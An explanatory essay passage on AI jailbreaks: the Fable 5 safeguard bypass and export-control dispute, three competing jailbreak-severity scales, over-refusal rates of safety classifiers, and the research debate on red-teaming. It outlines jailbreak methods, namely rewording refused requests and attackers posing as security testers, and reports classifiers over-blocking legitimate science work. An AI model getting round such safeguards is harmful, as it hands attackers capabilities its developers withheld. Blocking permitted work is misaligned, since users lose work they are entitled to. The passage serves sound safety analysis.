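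Moussouris had no reported financial stake, but she was also campaigning against the controls. She called on the government to lift them in her own post and signed an open letter with the same demand. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized the letter, and about 100 security professionals had signed it when Kahn wrote about it. They argued that Fable 5 was very good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Chinese models could do similar reviews. The signatories know the field well, though many also want the models for their own work.

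Moussouris denied that asking for repairs bypassed the safeguards at all, whereas Anthropic accepted that it did but called it a borderline case. Anthropic's account seems better on this point. Fable 5 refused a request and then gave much of the same information when the researchers reworded it, which is a jailbreak even if the information was harmless.

Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 explain how a real bypass could be nearly harmless. The Anthropic post that sets them out sorts hacking-related requests into four groups:

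- **Prohibited:** work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware.
- **High-risk dual use:** work that security professionals do but that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a system or finding flaws that other widely available models can't find.
- **Low-risk dual use:** work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other models can already find.
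- **Benign:** ordinary work, such as repairing simple or already identified flaws.

The classifiers also block many requests from the two safer groups, to reduce the chance that something dangerous gets through. Anthropic calls this the safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic says Amazon's technique only got through requests that fall within this margin. Whether that is right depends on what other models can do, since finding a flaw is low-risk if they can find it too and high-risk if they can't. Anthropic's test of weaker models therefore largely determined how serious the bypass was under the company's own rules.

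### The government's side

Fortune (2026) reports that the administration said it acted on national security grounds because hostile actors might jailbreak the models. According to CNAS, the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner".

The argument for caution was reasonable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model underneath, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. An official who heard three days after the launch that someone had got past the safeguards could not know what else the technique would make possible.

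Neither side seems to have had a full assessment when the order took effect. Anthropic said at first that it had only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak. That is hard to reconcile with an Axios report, cited by Kahn, that Anthropic's decision to have Moussouris review the research may have helped prompt the controls. If that report is right, she had something to review before 12 June. Perhaps Anthropic meant only the evidence the government had provided.

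The same report gives reason to doubt that the decision was purely technical. An unnamed source said the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Senator Mark Warner said the administration's hostility to Anthropic and its willingness to weaken other export controls raised questions about its motives. If the administration was hostile, its judgement is weaker evidence of how severe the jailbreak was, though the technical concern could still be right.

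Axios reports that Anthropic officials, including chief executive Dario Amodei, told the administration that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could do the same. The second point supports a low rating, but the first does not. A simple jailbreak is usually worse than a complicated one because more people can use it, so simplicity is reassuring only if the jailbreak gives them nothing new.

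### How Fable 5 came back

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations (more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. If Moussouris meant that nobody could block the technique, she was wrong, but the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, which is the kind of damage she had predicted. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their reported view of the old safeguards is notable because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

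When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's tests, also found the flaws described in Amazon's report. If Opus 4.8 answers, an attacker can still find those flaws, so the new classifier may have done little to prevent this. It would be more useful against someone who used the technique to look for flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find.

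### The three rating schemes

Software engineers have long had a common ten-point severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), on which EchoLeak scored 9.3. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when nobody can fully solve a security problem, organizations need a standard way to describe severity so they can decide what to deal with first.

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Anthropic outlined its own on 30 June, after starting work on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the fuller draft on 3 July. The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the ratings before then.

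The schemes rate much the same things under different names.

| What the scheme rates | CNAS | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the jailbreak lets an attacker do | Unlocks | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many tasks it works for | Universality | Breadth of capability gain | Capability scope |
| Whether it lasts through long conversations and agent tasks | Depth | No separate score | No separate score |
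| How little effort an attack takes | No separate score | Ease of weaponization | Ease of deployment |
| How easily others can get the jailbreak | Diffusion | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
| Final result | A judgement that guides the response | Level 0 to 4 | Low to critical |

#### Anthropic's scale

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

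The first score, capability gain, measures uplift, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score is 4, for expert-level output or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score, because an attacker who has to pick out the few good answers still needs expertise. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

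Otherwise, the assessor adds scores for the remaining three axes. Breadth is zero if the technique works on only one flaw. Ease of weaponization measures how much work, including skill with language models, an attacker needs to use the technique once they know it. Discoverability gets full marks if the technique is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gets zero if finding the technique takes months of specialist work or if a trusted researcher has kept it secret.

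The total gives a provisional level, which the assessor can raise but not lower. The assessor can raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Other reasons are that the developer can't fix the jailbreak quickly, or that combining it with another jailbreak makes it much more dangerous.

#### The Forum's scale

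The Frontier Model Forum's framework has similar axes but scores each from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain and scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores.

A gain of zero means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, legal or otherwise. For example, an attacker who jailbreaks a model to flood a website with traffic gains little, because criminals already sell that service. A gain of three means the jailbroken model is about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. A jailbreak could fit both descriptions if it removed every safeguard from a model no better than free ones, because the attacker would gain nothing new. The Forum's emphasis on existing tools suggests that such a jailbreak should score zero.

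A scope score of three means one technique works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign. For ease of deployment, a jailbreak scores zero if a knowledgeable person has to steer it, and three if a beginner can start an automated attack with little effort. The Forum warns that developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their ordinary policies and security ratings.

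#### CNAS's proposal

CNAS wrote its framework for governments and doesn't add up points. The framework's depth axis distinguishes jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that work throughout a longer conversation or an agent's long task. This matters because a network attack can take dozens of steps. The diffusion axis runs from a method that only one sophisticated team can use to a finished prompt that anyone can copy.

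It also links the rating to the response, which could range from fixing the one jailbreak to ending public access. In between, the developer could check users' identities or overhaul its safeguards. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which would protect them even if the attacker used a different model.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates its moving baseline with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In its example, someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw when no other tool or model can. The capability gain is high because the attacker gains a way into a huge number of systems whose owners don't know they are exposed. If the technique can't find anything else, it scores zero for breadth, but the assessor can still raise the severity level because of what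 it found.

Now suppose someone uses the same jailbreak on the same model today and gets the same answer. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the attacker could have learned about it by running one. Because the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0.

That result makes sense for deciding whether to fix the jailbreak. A developer that blocked it today would prevent almost no attacks, because attackers could use a scanner instead. But the rating would be a misleading measure of how much harm a flaw can do. A jailbreak can fall to CJS-0 as soon as others publish the same information, even though many companies may not yet have repaired their systems.

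### Rating one jailbreak three ways

Suppose a researcher finds a paragraph of text that gets a leading model to look for one type of flaw in online shops' software. The text works on any shop's code, and the model finds flaws that free models miss. It performs as well as it would without safeguards, though a human expert could find the same flaws in about a day. The jailbreak stops working if the model acts as an agent for more than a few steps, so an attacker would have to carry out the break-in by hand. The researcher spent months on costly automated searches to find the text and has told only the developer.

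The ratings below are plausible judgements, and another assessor might choose differently.

| Feature of the jailbreak | CNAS | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws that free models miss | Middling | Middling, because it saves an expert about a day | High, because it matches the unguarded model |
| Works for one type of flaw | Middling, because many requests in one field work | Low | Low |
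| Fails during long agent tasks | Low | No separate score | No separate score |
| Leaves the break-in to the attacker | No separate score | Low | Low |
| Known only to the researcher and the developer | Low | Zero | Zero |

The scales differ most in how they score gain. For a top score, Anthropic's draft requires output that is expert-level or of great help to experts, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. The Forum's final rating would probably be higher, both because of this difference and because a high gain score limits how far low scores elsewhere can pull the rating down. On Anthropic's scale, those low scores reduce the total. An official using CNAS's axes would probably ask the developer to fix the jailbreak but would have little reason to shut the model down.

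If the researcher then posts the text online, the bottom row goes from the lowest score to the highest under all three schemes. The jailbreak could suddenly become much more urgent, although neither the text nor the model has changed.

A month later, a free model can find the same flaws. The gain falls to zero, so Anthropic's scoring stops at CJS-0, and the Forum's ceiling keeps its rating low too. The CNAS rating for unlocks also falls, but a low score there doesn't automatically end the assessment, so an official could still worry about a public jailbreak that works on any shop.

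The same method shows why the dispute over Fable 5 was so hard to settle. "Fix this code" would score very high for discoverability, because many programmers type something like it every day. If Anthropic is right that the prompt gave attackers nothing new, it still gets CJS-0. If it gave them even a moderate gain, the level could be much higher because the prompt is so simple. The rating depends almost entirely on the score for how much the prompt helped attackers, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about.

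### Problems with the ratings

#### Developers grade themselves

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks by their own criteria, often without publishing them, so a jailbreak that one company rates as most severe might be of little concern to another. Developers also like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to play down a successful jailbreak.

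A shared scale would make the criteria public but would not change who applies them. The industry supports the Frontier Model Forum, whose six member firms all develop AI models that people may jailbreak. Anthropic's rule against lowering a provisional level partly protects against later pressure, but a developer that wants a low rating can score the capability gain as zero at the start, which ends the scoring.

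Anthropic wrote on 30 June that all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 were minor. That may include AISI's jailbreak, which AISI had extended from single exchanges to long agent tasks and which would get the highest rating on CNAS's depth axis. Anthropic may still be right that this jailbreak unlocked little of importance, but outsiders can't confirm that from the company's own label.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several developers and rate it. This would have answered the central question about Fable 5 more convincingly than Anthropic's own test. But the suspicion about the government's motives shows that officials may not be neutral graders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave prefer an independent organization that takes reports, grades them by a standard method and notifies every affected developer. Gleave's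 organization tests models for developers, so he stands to benefit somewhat from a larger role for outsiders, but the case for that role is good even without his support.

#### The baseline depends on the attacker

"Existing tools" means different things to different attackers. A state agency has private tools and trained staff, while a beginner may never have used a security scanner. Anthropic's draft gives more weight to help that experts would value, so a jailbreak that lets a beginner do what any expert can do would score lower.

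The low-skilled criminal who ran hijacked computers with Gemini's help may have depended on his jailbreak, but an assessor might rate its gain as fairly low because it would have saved an expert little time. Giving more weight to experts' gains makes sense if the main concern is a rare and devastating attack. It is less suitable for common crimes, where small gains for thousands of beginners could add up to more harm.

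#### A moving baseline can hide rising risk

The Forum expects a score of zero to mean something different in 2028 than in 2026, because other tools will have improved. This keeps the scale useful for comparing jailbreaks, but ratings can stay the same or fall even as attacks become easier.

Suppose that in 2026 one model can be jailbroken to attack small companies automatically, and nothing else can do it. The jailbreak is rated critical. By 2028, ten models can do the same, most of them with weak safeguards, and a new jailbreak of any one of them is rated zero. Both ratings are correct, but small companies are in much more danger in 2028 than in 2026.

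The zero ratings could also discourage developers from fixing jailbreaks, since each developer can point to its rivals' models. Publishing a second rating against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026, could reduce this problem. The first rating would help developers decide which jailbreak to fix, and the second would show how much attackers can now do.

#### Most harms are outside the scales

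Anthropic's draft and the Forum's framework cover only cyberattacks. Even some computer crime, including ordinary fraud and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, falls outside Anthropic's cyber classifiers. Neither the draft nor the framework was built for a chatbot that gives a suicidal teenager information about suicide methods, or for one that helps with a biological weapon. CNAS's axes are general enough to cover weapons, but CNAS did not work out scores for them.

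Cyberattacks are probably the easiest place to start. An assessor can give the same code to several models and scanners and see which ones find the flaw, whereas nobody can safely test whether two sets of instructions for a pathogen work equally well.

The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, from the security group 0DIN, is broader. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, explains that it covers illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright. It rates each answer from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content it contains, then combines the results into a score out of ten. Because it measures prohibited content rather than uplift, a chatbot that recited a banned chapter from a library book could get a high score without giving the reader anything new.

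### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak needs somewhere to report it before anyone can rate it, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Those programmes cover traditional problems, such as stolen company data or access to someone else's account.

Google says that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google is right that a jailbreak often has no single faulty line of code to repair, but a slow repair doesn't justify refusing a report. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe but could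 not describe the technique that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement.

SpaceXAI's bounty programme directs reports about model behaviour to the same safety email address that sent Barton-Cooper only an automated reply. He and Gleave report no explanation from SpaceXAI or Meta for the exclusion. They suspect that fear of lawsuits may play a part, since a developer that records a warning and fails to act on it gives a future victim evidence of negligence. This is a guess about motives, and a small or disorganized safety team could also explain the silence.

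The Fable 5 dispute led Anthropic to open a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model through HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws. Unlike Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons, this one doesn't require a secrecy agreement. Researchers can tell other affected developers and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but they don't get paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the shutdown, not to any difference in danger, and want the same terms for other kinds of jailbreak.

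Anthropic's severity scale gives these researchers an incentive to publicize jailbreaks. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps secret can score zero for discoverability, but it would get the maximum score if it were on social media. Researchers who act responsibly may therefore get a lower rating and a slower response. Anthropic says it will start work on the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity, and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Because another researcher or a criminal may find a privately reported jailbreak before the fix is ready, Anthropic could also rate each private report as if the technique were already public, which would remove much of the incentive.

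## Whether developers should try to stop jailbreaks at the model

A severity rating helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but using it this way assumes that fixing jailbreaks is a good way to prevent misuse. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model nobody could jailbreak would still help people do harm, and that the main defences belong outside the model.

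### The argument from missing context

Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether an answer is harmful usually depends on who uses it and what for.
2. The model doesn't have this information, and an attacker can withhold it.
3. A model that judges the request alone will therefore help with some misuse and refuse some legitimate work.
4. So the main defences should be where attackers use the output.

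Their best example is phishing. Suppose an email says that a project is due today and asks the recipient to open an attachment. A manager and a fraudster could send the same words. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model never sees, so the model could refuse all phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. A mail scanner can inspect the attachment, and a list of known malicious sites can block a link, whoever wrote the message.

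The fraudster in this example doesn't need a jailbreak, and neither do attackers who split a task between several models. Narayanan and Kapoor think jailbreaks are potentially fixable, and worry more about the misuse that would remain if developers fixed them all. They give disinformation as another example, citing research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarize real news stories for a campaigner, who would then add the misleading context.

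The fourth step follows from the first three only if defences outside the model also work better than refusals or are less of a burden. Mail scanners have had a couple of decades to improve, but other harms have no equivalent. A reader of the essay suggested better ventilation and pandemic preparedness as defences against engineered pathogens, since both are worth having against natural ones. But they would take years to build and would only limit an outbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that defences of this kind place a heavy burden on everyone else. For example, everyone has to check more of what they see because any video might now be fake.

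The second step is true of a single request but, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out, less true of a developer that can review a whole account. Someone who investigates an account afterwards may have hundreds of requests to judge from, and sometimes a completed attack as evidence of intent. This kind of review is a good way to catch a fraudster who sends emails every day, but it helps little when most of the harm comes from the first answer.

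### When the model is the right place

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that Narayanan and Kapoor were right on several important points but that their blanket conclusion was unhelpful. Cullen argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that choosing between them takes careful judgement.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as sexual material about children, and say training models to refuse has some use. They mainly disagree with Cullen about how common the exceptions are.

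Anthropic's rules for Claude Fable 5 include both kinds. Context matters little for the ban on writing ransomware, because an honest user loses little when the model refuses.

Breaking into a company's network is different, because the same commands are a crime or a paid service depending on whether the company agreed. Anthropic accepts that what matters is who does the work and with what authorization, and thus agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the model lacks the context. But it plans to block requests for this work from everyone until it can limit access to people it trusts.

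These rules are harder to apply to phishing. They prohibit phishing that delivers malware, but the cyber classifiers don't cover fraud without malware. Both kinds of email could have the same wording, so a classifier can enforce the rule only if the user reveals what the attachment contains. Narayanan and Kapoor's example therefore still applies to one of the most heavily guarded models of 2026.

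#### What each mistake costs

Missing context makes mistakes inevitable, but whether to refuse also depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the chance that a request comes from an attacker, H the harm that an answer would add on average if it does, and C the cost of refusing an honest user. Refusing is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that refusing an honest user costs $1, and that helping a fraudster write a phishing email adds only $2 of harm, because scanners stop most such emails and the fraudster could have written one by hand. The model should then refuse only if more than one in three of these requests come from fraudsters. If the request is for a missing step in making a weapon, and helping an attacker adds $1 million of harm on average, refusing is worthwhile even if only about one request in a million comes from an attacker.

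The model has equally little information about the user in both cases, but the right decision differs. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is therefore convincing for common, moderate harms and much weaker for rare catastrophes. It becomes stronger again if the attacker can get the same answer from an unguarded model, because H is then close to zero.

#### Supplying the context

Developers could also give the system some of the context it lacks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that when safety systems consider context, they usually infer it from the conversation, where attackers can invent it. The spies and criminals did this when they told Claude and Gemini that they were security testers. The paper proposes relying on information that is harder to fake, such as a confirmed employer or a bank-style identity check.

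Identity checks should work well for requests such as network testing, where most of the doubt is about who is asking, but they would not solve the whole problem. An attacker with stolen access keys, like the activist who used keys belonging to Anthropic's customers, might also gain the customers' permissions. The checks also exclude some honest people, such as an independent researcher without an employer, and confirming that someone works in marketing doesn't show what is in the attachment.

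Developers can also limit what the model is able to do. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) describes three places to set hard limits: the training data, the model's internal workings, and the safeguards around its inputs and outputs. If the detective-novel bot had never learned who the murderer was, no jailbreak could make it reveal the name. But honest users would lose the information too, and this approach wouldn't stop phishing, since a model that can write ordinary emails can also write phishing emails.

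### What it costs to block more

A classifier estimates how dangerous a request looks, and the developer sets the level at which the system blocks it. A stricter setting catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent requests. Anthropic built a safety margin into Fable 5's classifiers by deliberately choosing a strict setting. This makes jailbreaks harder because the classifiers block even doubtful requests, so an attacker has to make a dangerous request look clearly innocent. Anthropic expected the margin to frustrate users and accepted that.

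Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate classifier blocks mostly innocent ones. Suppose 10 requests in every million are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 0.05% of traffic, including all 10. It blocks 500 of every million requests, and 490 of those are innocent.

#### Measured rates

Developers have published a few measurements, but they count different things.

| Safeguards | What the figure counts | Rate |
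|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | Added refusals in ordinary traffic | 0.38% |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | Harmless chemistry questions blocked, general exam | 1.50% |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | Harmless chemistry questions blocked, graduate-level exam | 26.05% |
| Anthropic's January 2026 classifiers | Ordinary traffic flagged | 0.05% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Sessions in which a weaker model took over | under 5% |

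The first figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic says the increase was not statistically significant. The chemistry figures, from Sharma and colleagues, show how much an average can understate the effect on some users. Most people never ask a chatbot a hard chemistry question, but a chemist who does so all day could run into the safeguards constantly.

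Better classifiers can reduce wrongful refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions while stopping the same share of attacks. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 flagged far less traffic than the 2025 ones refused. But they covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an average for all traffic doesn't show how often they flagged chemists' questions.

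Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5, as reported by Tech Jacks Solutions, looks worse partly because it counts whole sessions. If a session contains 20 requests and each independently has a 0.26% chance of triggering the safeguards, about 5% of sessions will trigger them at least once. The figure also isn't a false-positive rate, because some of the requests that triggered the safeguards will have been dangerous.

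Independent tests suggest that Fable 5's safeguards make it much less useful to scientists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the safeguards counted against it, moving it from second place to 94th. If every blocked question counted as wrong, and the blocked questions were no harder than the rest, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the questions.

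The loss is smaller when a weaker model answers the blocked requests. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the safeguards sent to it. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks. The effect on the overall score was small, although a user who needed one of the diverted tasks might have noticed it.

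#### What the blocking buys

The benefit can be large. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) reports that, in Anthropic's automated tests, the 2025 classifiers reduced jailbreaks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a public trial that February, four participants still got past all eight levels after five days. According to Anthropic, the classifiers also added 23.7% to the computation needed for each answer, though the company has since reduced that increase considerably.

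Adding 0.38% to refusals is a small drawback for such a large reduction if the blocked answers could help someone build a weapon, but it would be hard to justify for rude poems. Blocking 40% of graduate-level science questions is a much bigger drawback. Anthropic seems to have agreed that it had blocked too much in at least one field, since in August 2026 it narrowed its biology classifiers so that far fewer benign requests would trigger them.

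Users can adapt to a refusal only if they can see it. Some of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered requests about developing advanced language models, were initially invisible. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and would make them visible. It warned that there might be more false positives while it refined the classifiers. A false positive that the user can see is usually less harmful than a hidden one, because a researcher who doesn't know that a safeguard has changed an answer may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

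### Whether a harmless jailbreak is a warning

So far, the case for stopping jailbreaks has rested on the harm they do now. Some researchers also worry about harmless jailbreaks, because they think these show that developers can't control their models.

Soon after ChatGPT came out in 2022, Scott Alexander wrote about its jailbreaks on his blog Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI had worked hard to stop the chatbot from making racist remarks, but users found ways to get them anyway. Alexander asked readers to put aside how much they cared about the remarks. He was concerned that a leading company had failed to enforce a rule with its best methods, and that people in the field admitted they had nothing better ready for more powerful systems.

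Alexander compared this with an experiment by Redwood Research, which trained a model to write stories without violence. Its researchers had to find and correct 6,000 failures to halve the failure rate, and clever prompts could still make the model write violence. He thought another 6,000 corrections might halve the rate again but never bring it to zero. If every 6,000 corrections did halve it, reducing failures from one in 100 to one in a million would take about 80,000. A failure rate of one in a million is fine for writing stories, but perhaps not for a system that makes millions of decisions and could cause a disaster with a single bad one.

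Alexander also predicted that OpenAI would probably solve its public-relations problem. He expected chatbots to become about as secure as ordinary computer systems, which only intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can break. That describes the best-defended models of 2026 fairly well, since experts need hours or days to jailbreak them, but it doesn't describe Grok 4.5.

#### Testing the worst case

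In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) also used a fairly harmless failure to study a more serious one. They tried to make models produce toxic language, mainly because a program could detect it by checking for words on a list. They compared their work to testing a self-driving car in the worst possible conditions, even if nobody expects an attacker to try to crash it.

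Low success rates for jailbreak attacks may reflect weak attacks as much as strong safeguards. Carlini and colleagues found that the better of two existing attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, but at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, which had been through such training. When they tested attacks on cases where they knew a successful input existed, however, the attacks failed to find it. They also found that specially altered images could make models that accept pictures produce almost any forbidden text.

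Carlini and colleagues note that some researchers think sufficiently advanced models could threaten humanity's survival unless developers align them (make them act as intended). They write that if this is true, an attack that succeeded even once would be devastating. Their results support the claim that safety training can fail under attack, but the experiments don't show that future models will be that dangerous.

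#### Why most jailbreaks say little about control

A failed safeguard is a warning only if the developer tried hard to make it work. OpenAI tried to prevent racist remarks in 2022, but leading developers now concentrate their strongest safeguards on the most dangerous topics. Anthropic doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, because the company publishes them. Getting Claude to repeat them therefore doesn't show whether someone could get its help with a nerve agent.

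This objection applies to most jailbreaks that people post for fun, but not to failures of the strongest defences, such as AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. Those cases show that a developer can make a serious effort to enforce a rule and still fail.

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* (Rando, 2025) treats jailbreaks partly as a test of how well developers can make models behave as intended. Rando accepts that systems have become harder to break in practice, but a later version of the post attributes most of the gain to closed systems with many components. In his view, nobody has solved the problem of making them withstand the worst possible input.

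A classifier needs a description of what to block. Anthropic could write one for chemical weapons, but nobody can list every harmful thing a capable agent might do while running a company's computers. A strong classifier can therefore greatly reduce misuse without giving the developer much more control over the model.

Jailbreaks are weaker evidence about Alexander's other worry, that a clever model might behave well only while people watch it. A jailbroken model is usually doing what its user asked, so the jailbreak doesn't show that the model has aims of its own. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* makes a similar case about future systems, but the difficulty it cites isn't jailbreaks. It quotes two OpenAI researchers, who wrote in 2023 that current training methods depend on human supervision and that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than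 themselves. Solving jailbreaks would leave that problem in place. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that has long warned about such systems.)

### What researchers should test

If only some jailbreaks are informative, researchers should look for those. Rando complains that many papers only slightly improve a known attack, for instance by finding another fictional scenario that raises its success rate by 5%. He compares this with research on buffer overflows, an old type of software flaw. After the first well-known attack, the valuable work came from new ways to exploit the flaw and new defences, not from hundreds of variations on the same attack.

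Rando recommends attacking systems whose developers claim they are robust, looking for new types of weakness, and studying new uses such as agents. Some colleagues replied that working on even minor papers trains people who may later make a breakthrough. He largely agreed, but thought those people could learn as much from more promising problems.

Wang and colleagues want testers to make their tests realistic by starting from the rules of a specific product and considering who would attack it, how many attempts that person could make, and what they would gain. A realistic attacker on a closed model has a limited number of attempts, since the provider can ban the account or fix the weakness. An attacker can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, so a test that allows only prompts underestimates what an attacker can do. Wang and colleagues also prioritize testing long conversations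 over single messages, because models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks often remain vulnerable in longer exchanges.

To follow this approach, a tester of the bakery's refund bot would open an ordinary customer account and try to get another customer's money until the bakery blocked the account. The bakery would learn much more from this test than from a thousand attempts to make the bot swear.

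Wang and colleagues also warn against relying on attack success rates. If a tester makes one attempt and it works, the rate is 100%. If the tester then makes 99 more attempts that fail, the rate drops to 1%, although the model is as vulnerable as before.

Testers should evaluate monitoring as well as refusals, by checking whether an attacker can complete a harmful task undetected. A single harmful answer is critical only when it can do enormous damage. For most other misuse, a developer can limit the total harm by finding and banning the few users responsible. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that misuse is easier to detect afterwards.

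Narayanan and Kapoor would change the purpose of testing more radically. They think someone can always misuse a model, so red-teamers should find out what new things attackers can do with it and warn defenders in time. If a model can carry out every stage of a phishing attack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces, email providers and banks need to know even if its safeguards currently hold. Tests of a product's rules can't provide that warning because they measure its safeguards, not the model's abilities.

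Testing against a product's own rules has another weakness, which Wang and colleagues discuss as an alternative view. If a developer permits almost everything, its model will break few rules even if it helps criminals a great deal. Researchers need a common standard of harm to compare such a developer with a stricter one, but they would then have to agree on what counts as harmful, which often depends on context. Wang and colleagues started from each product's rules because of this difficulty.
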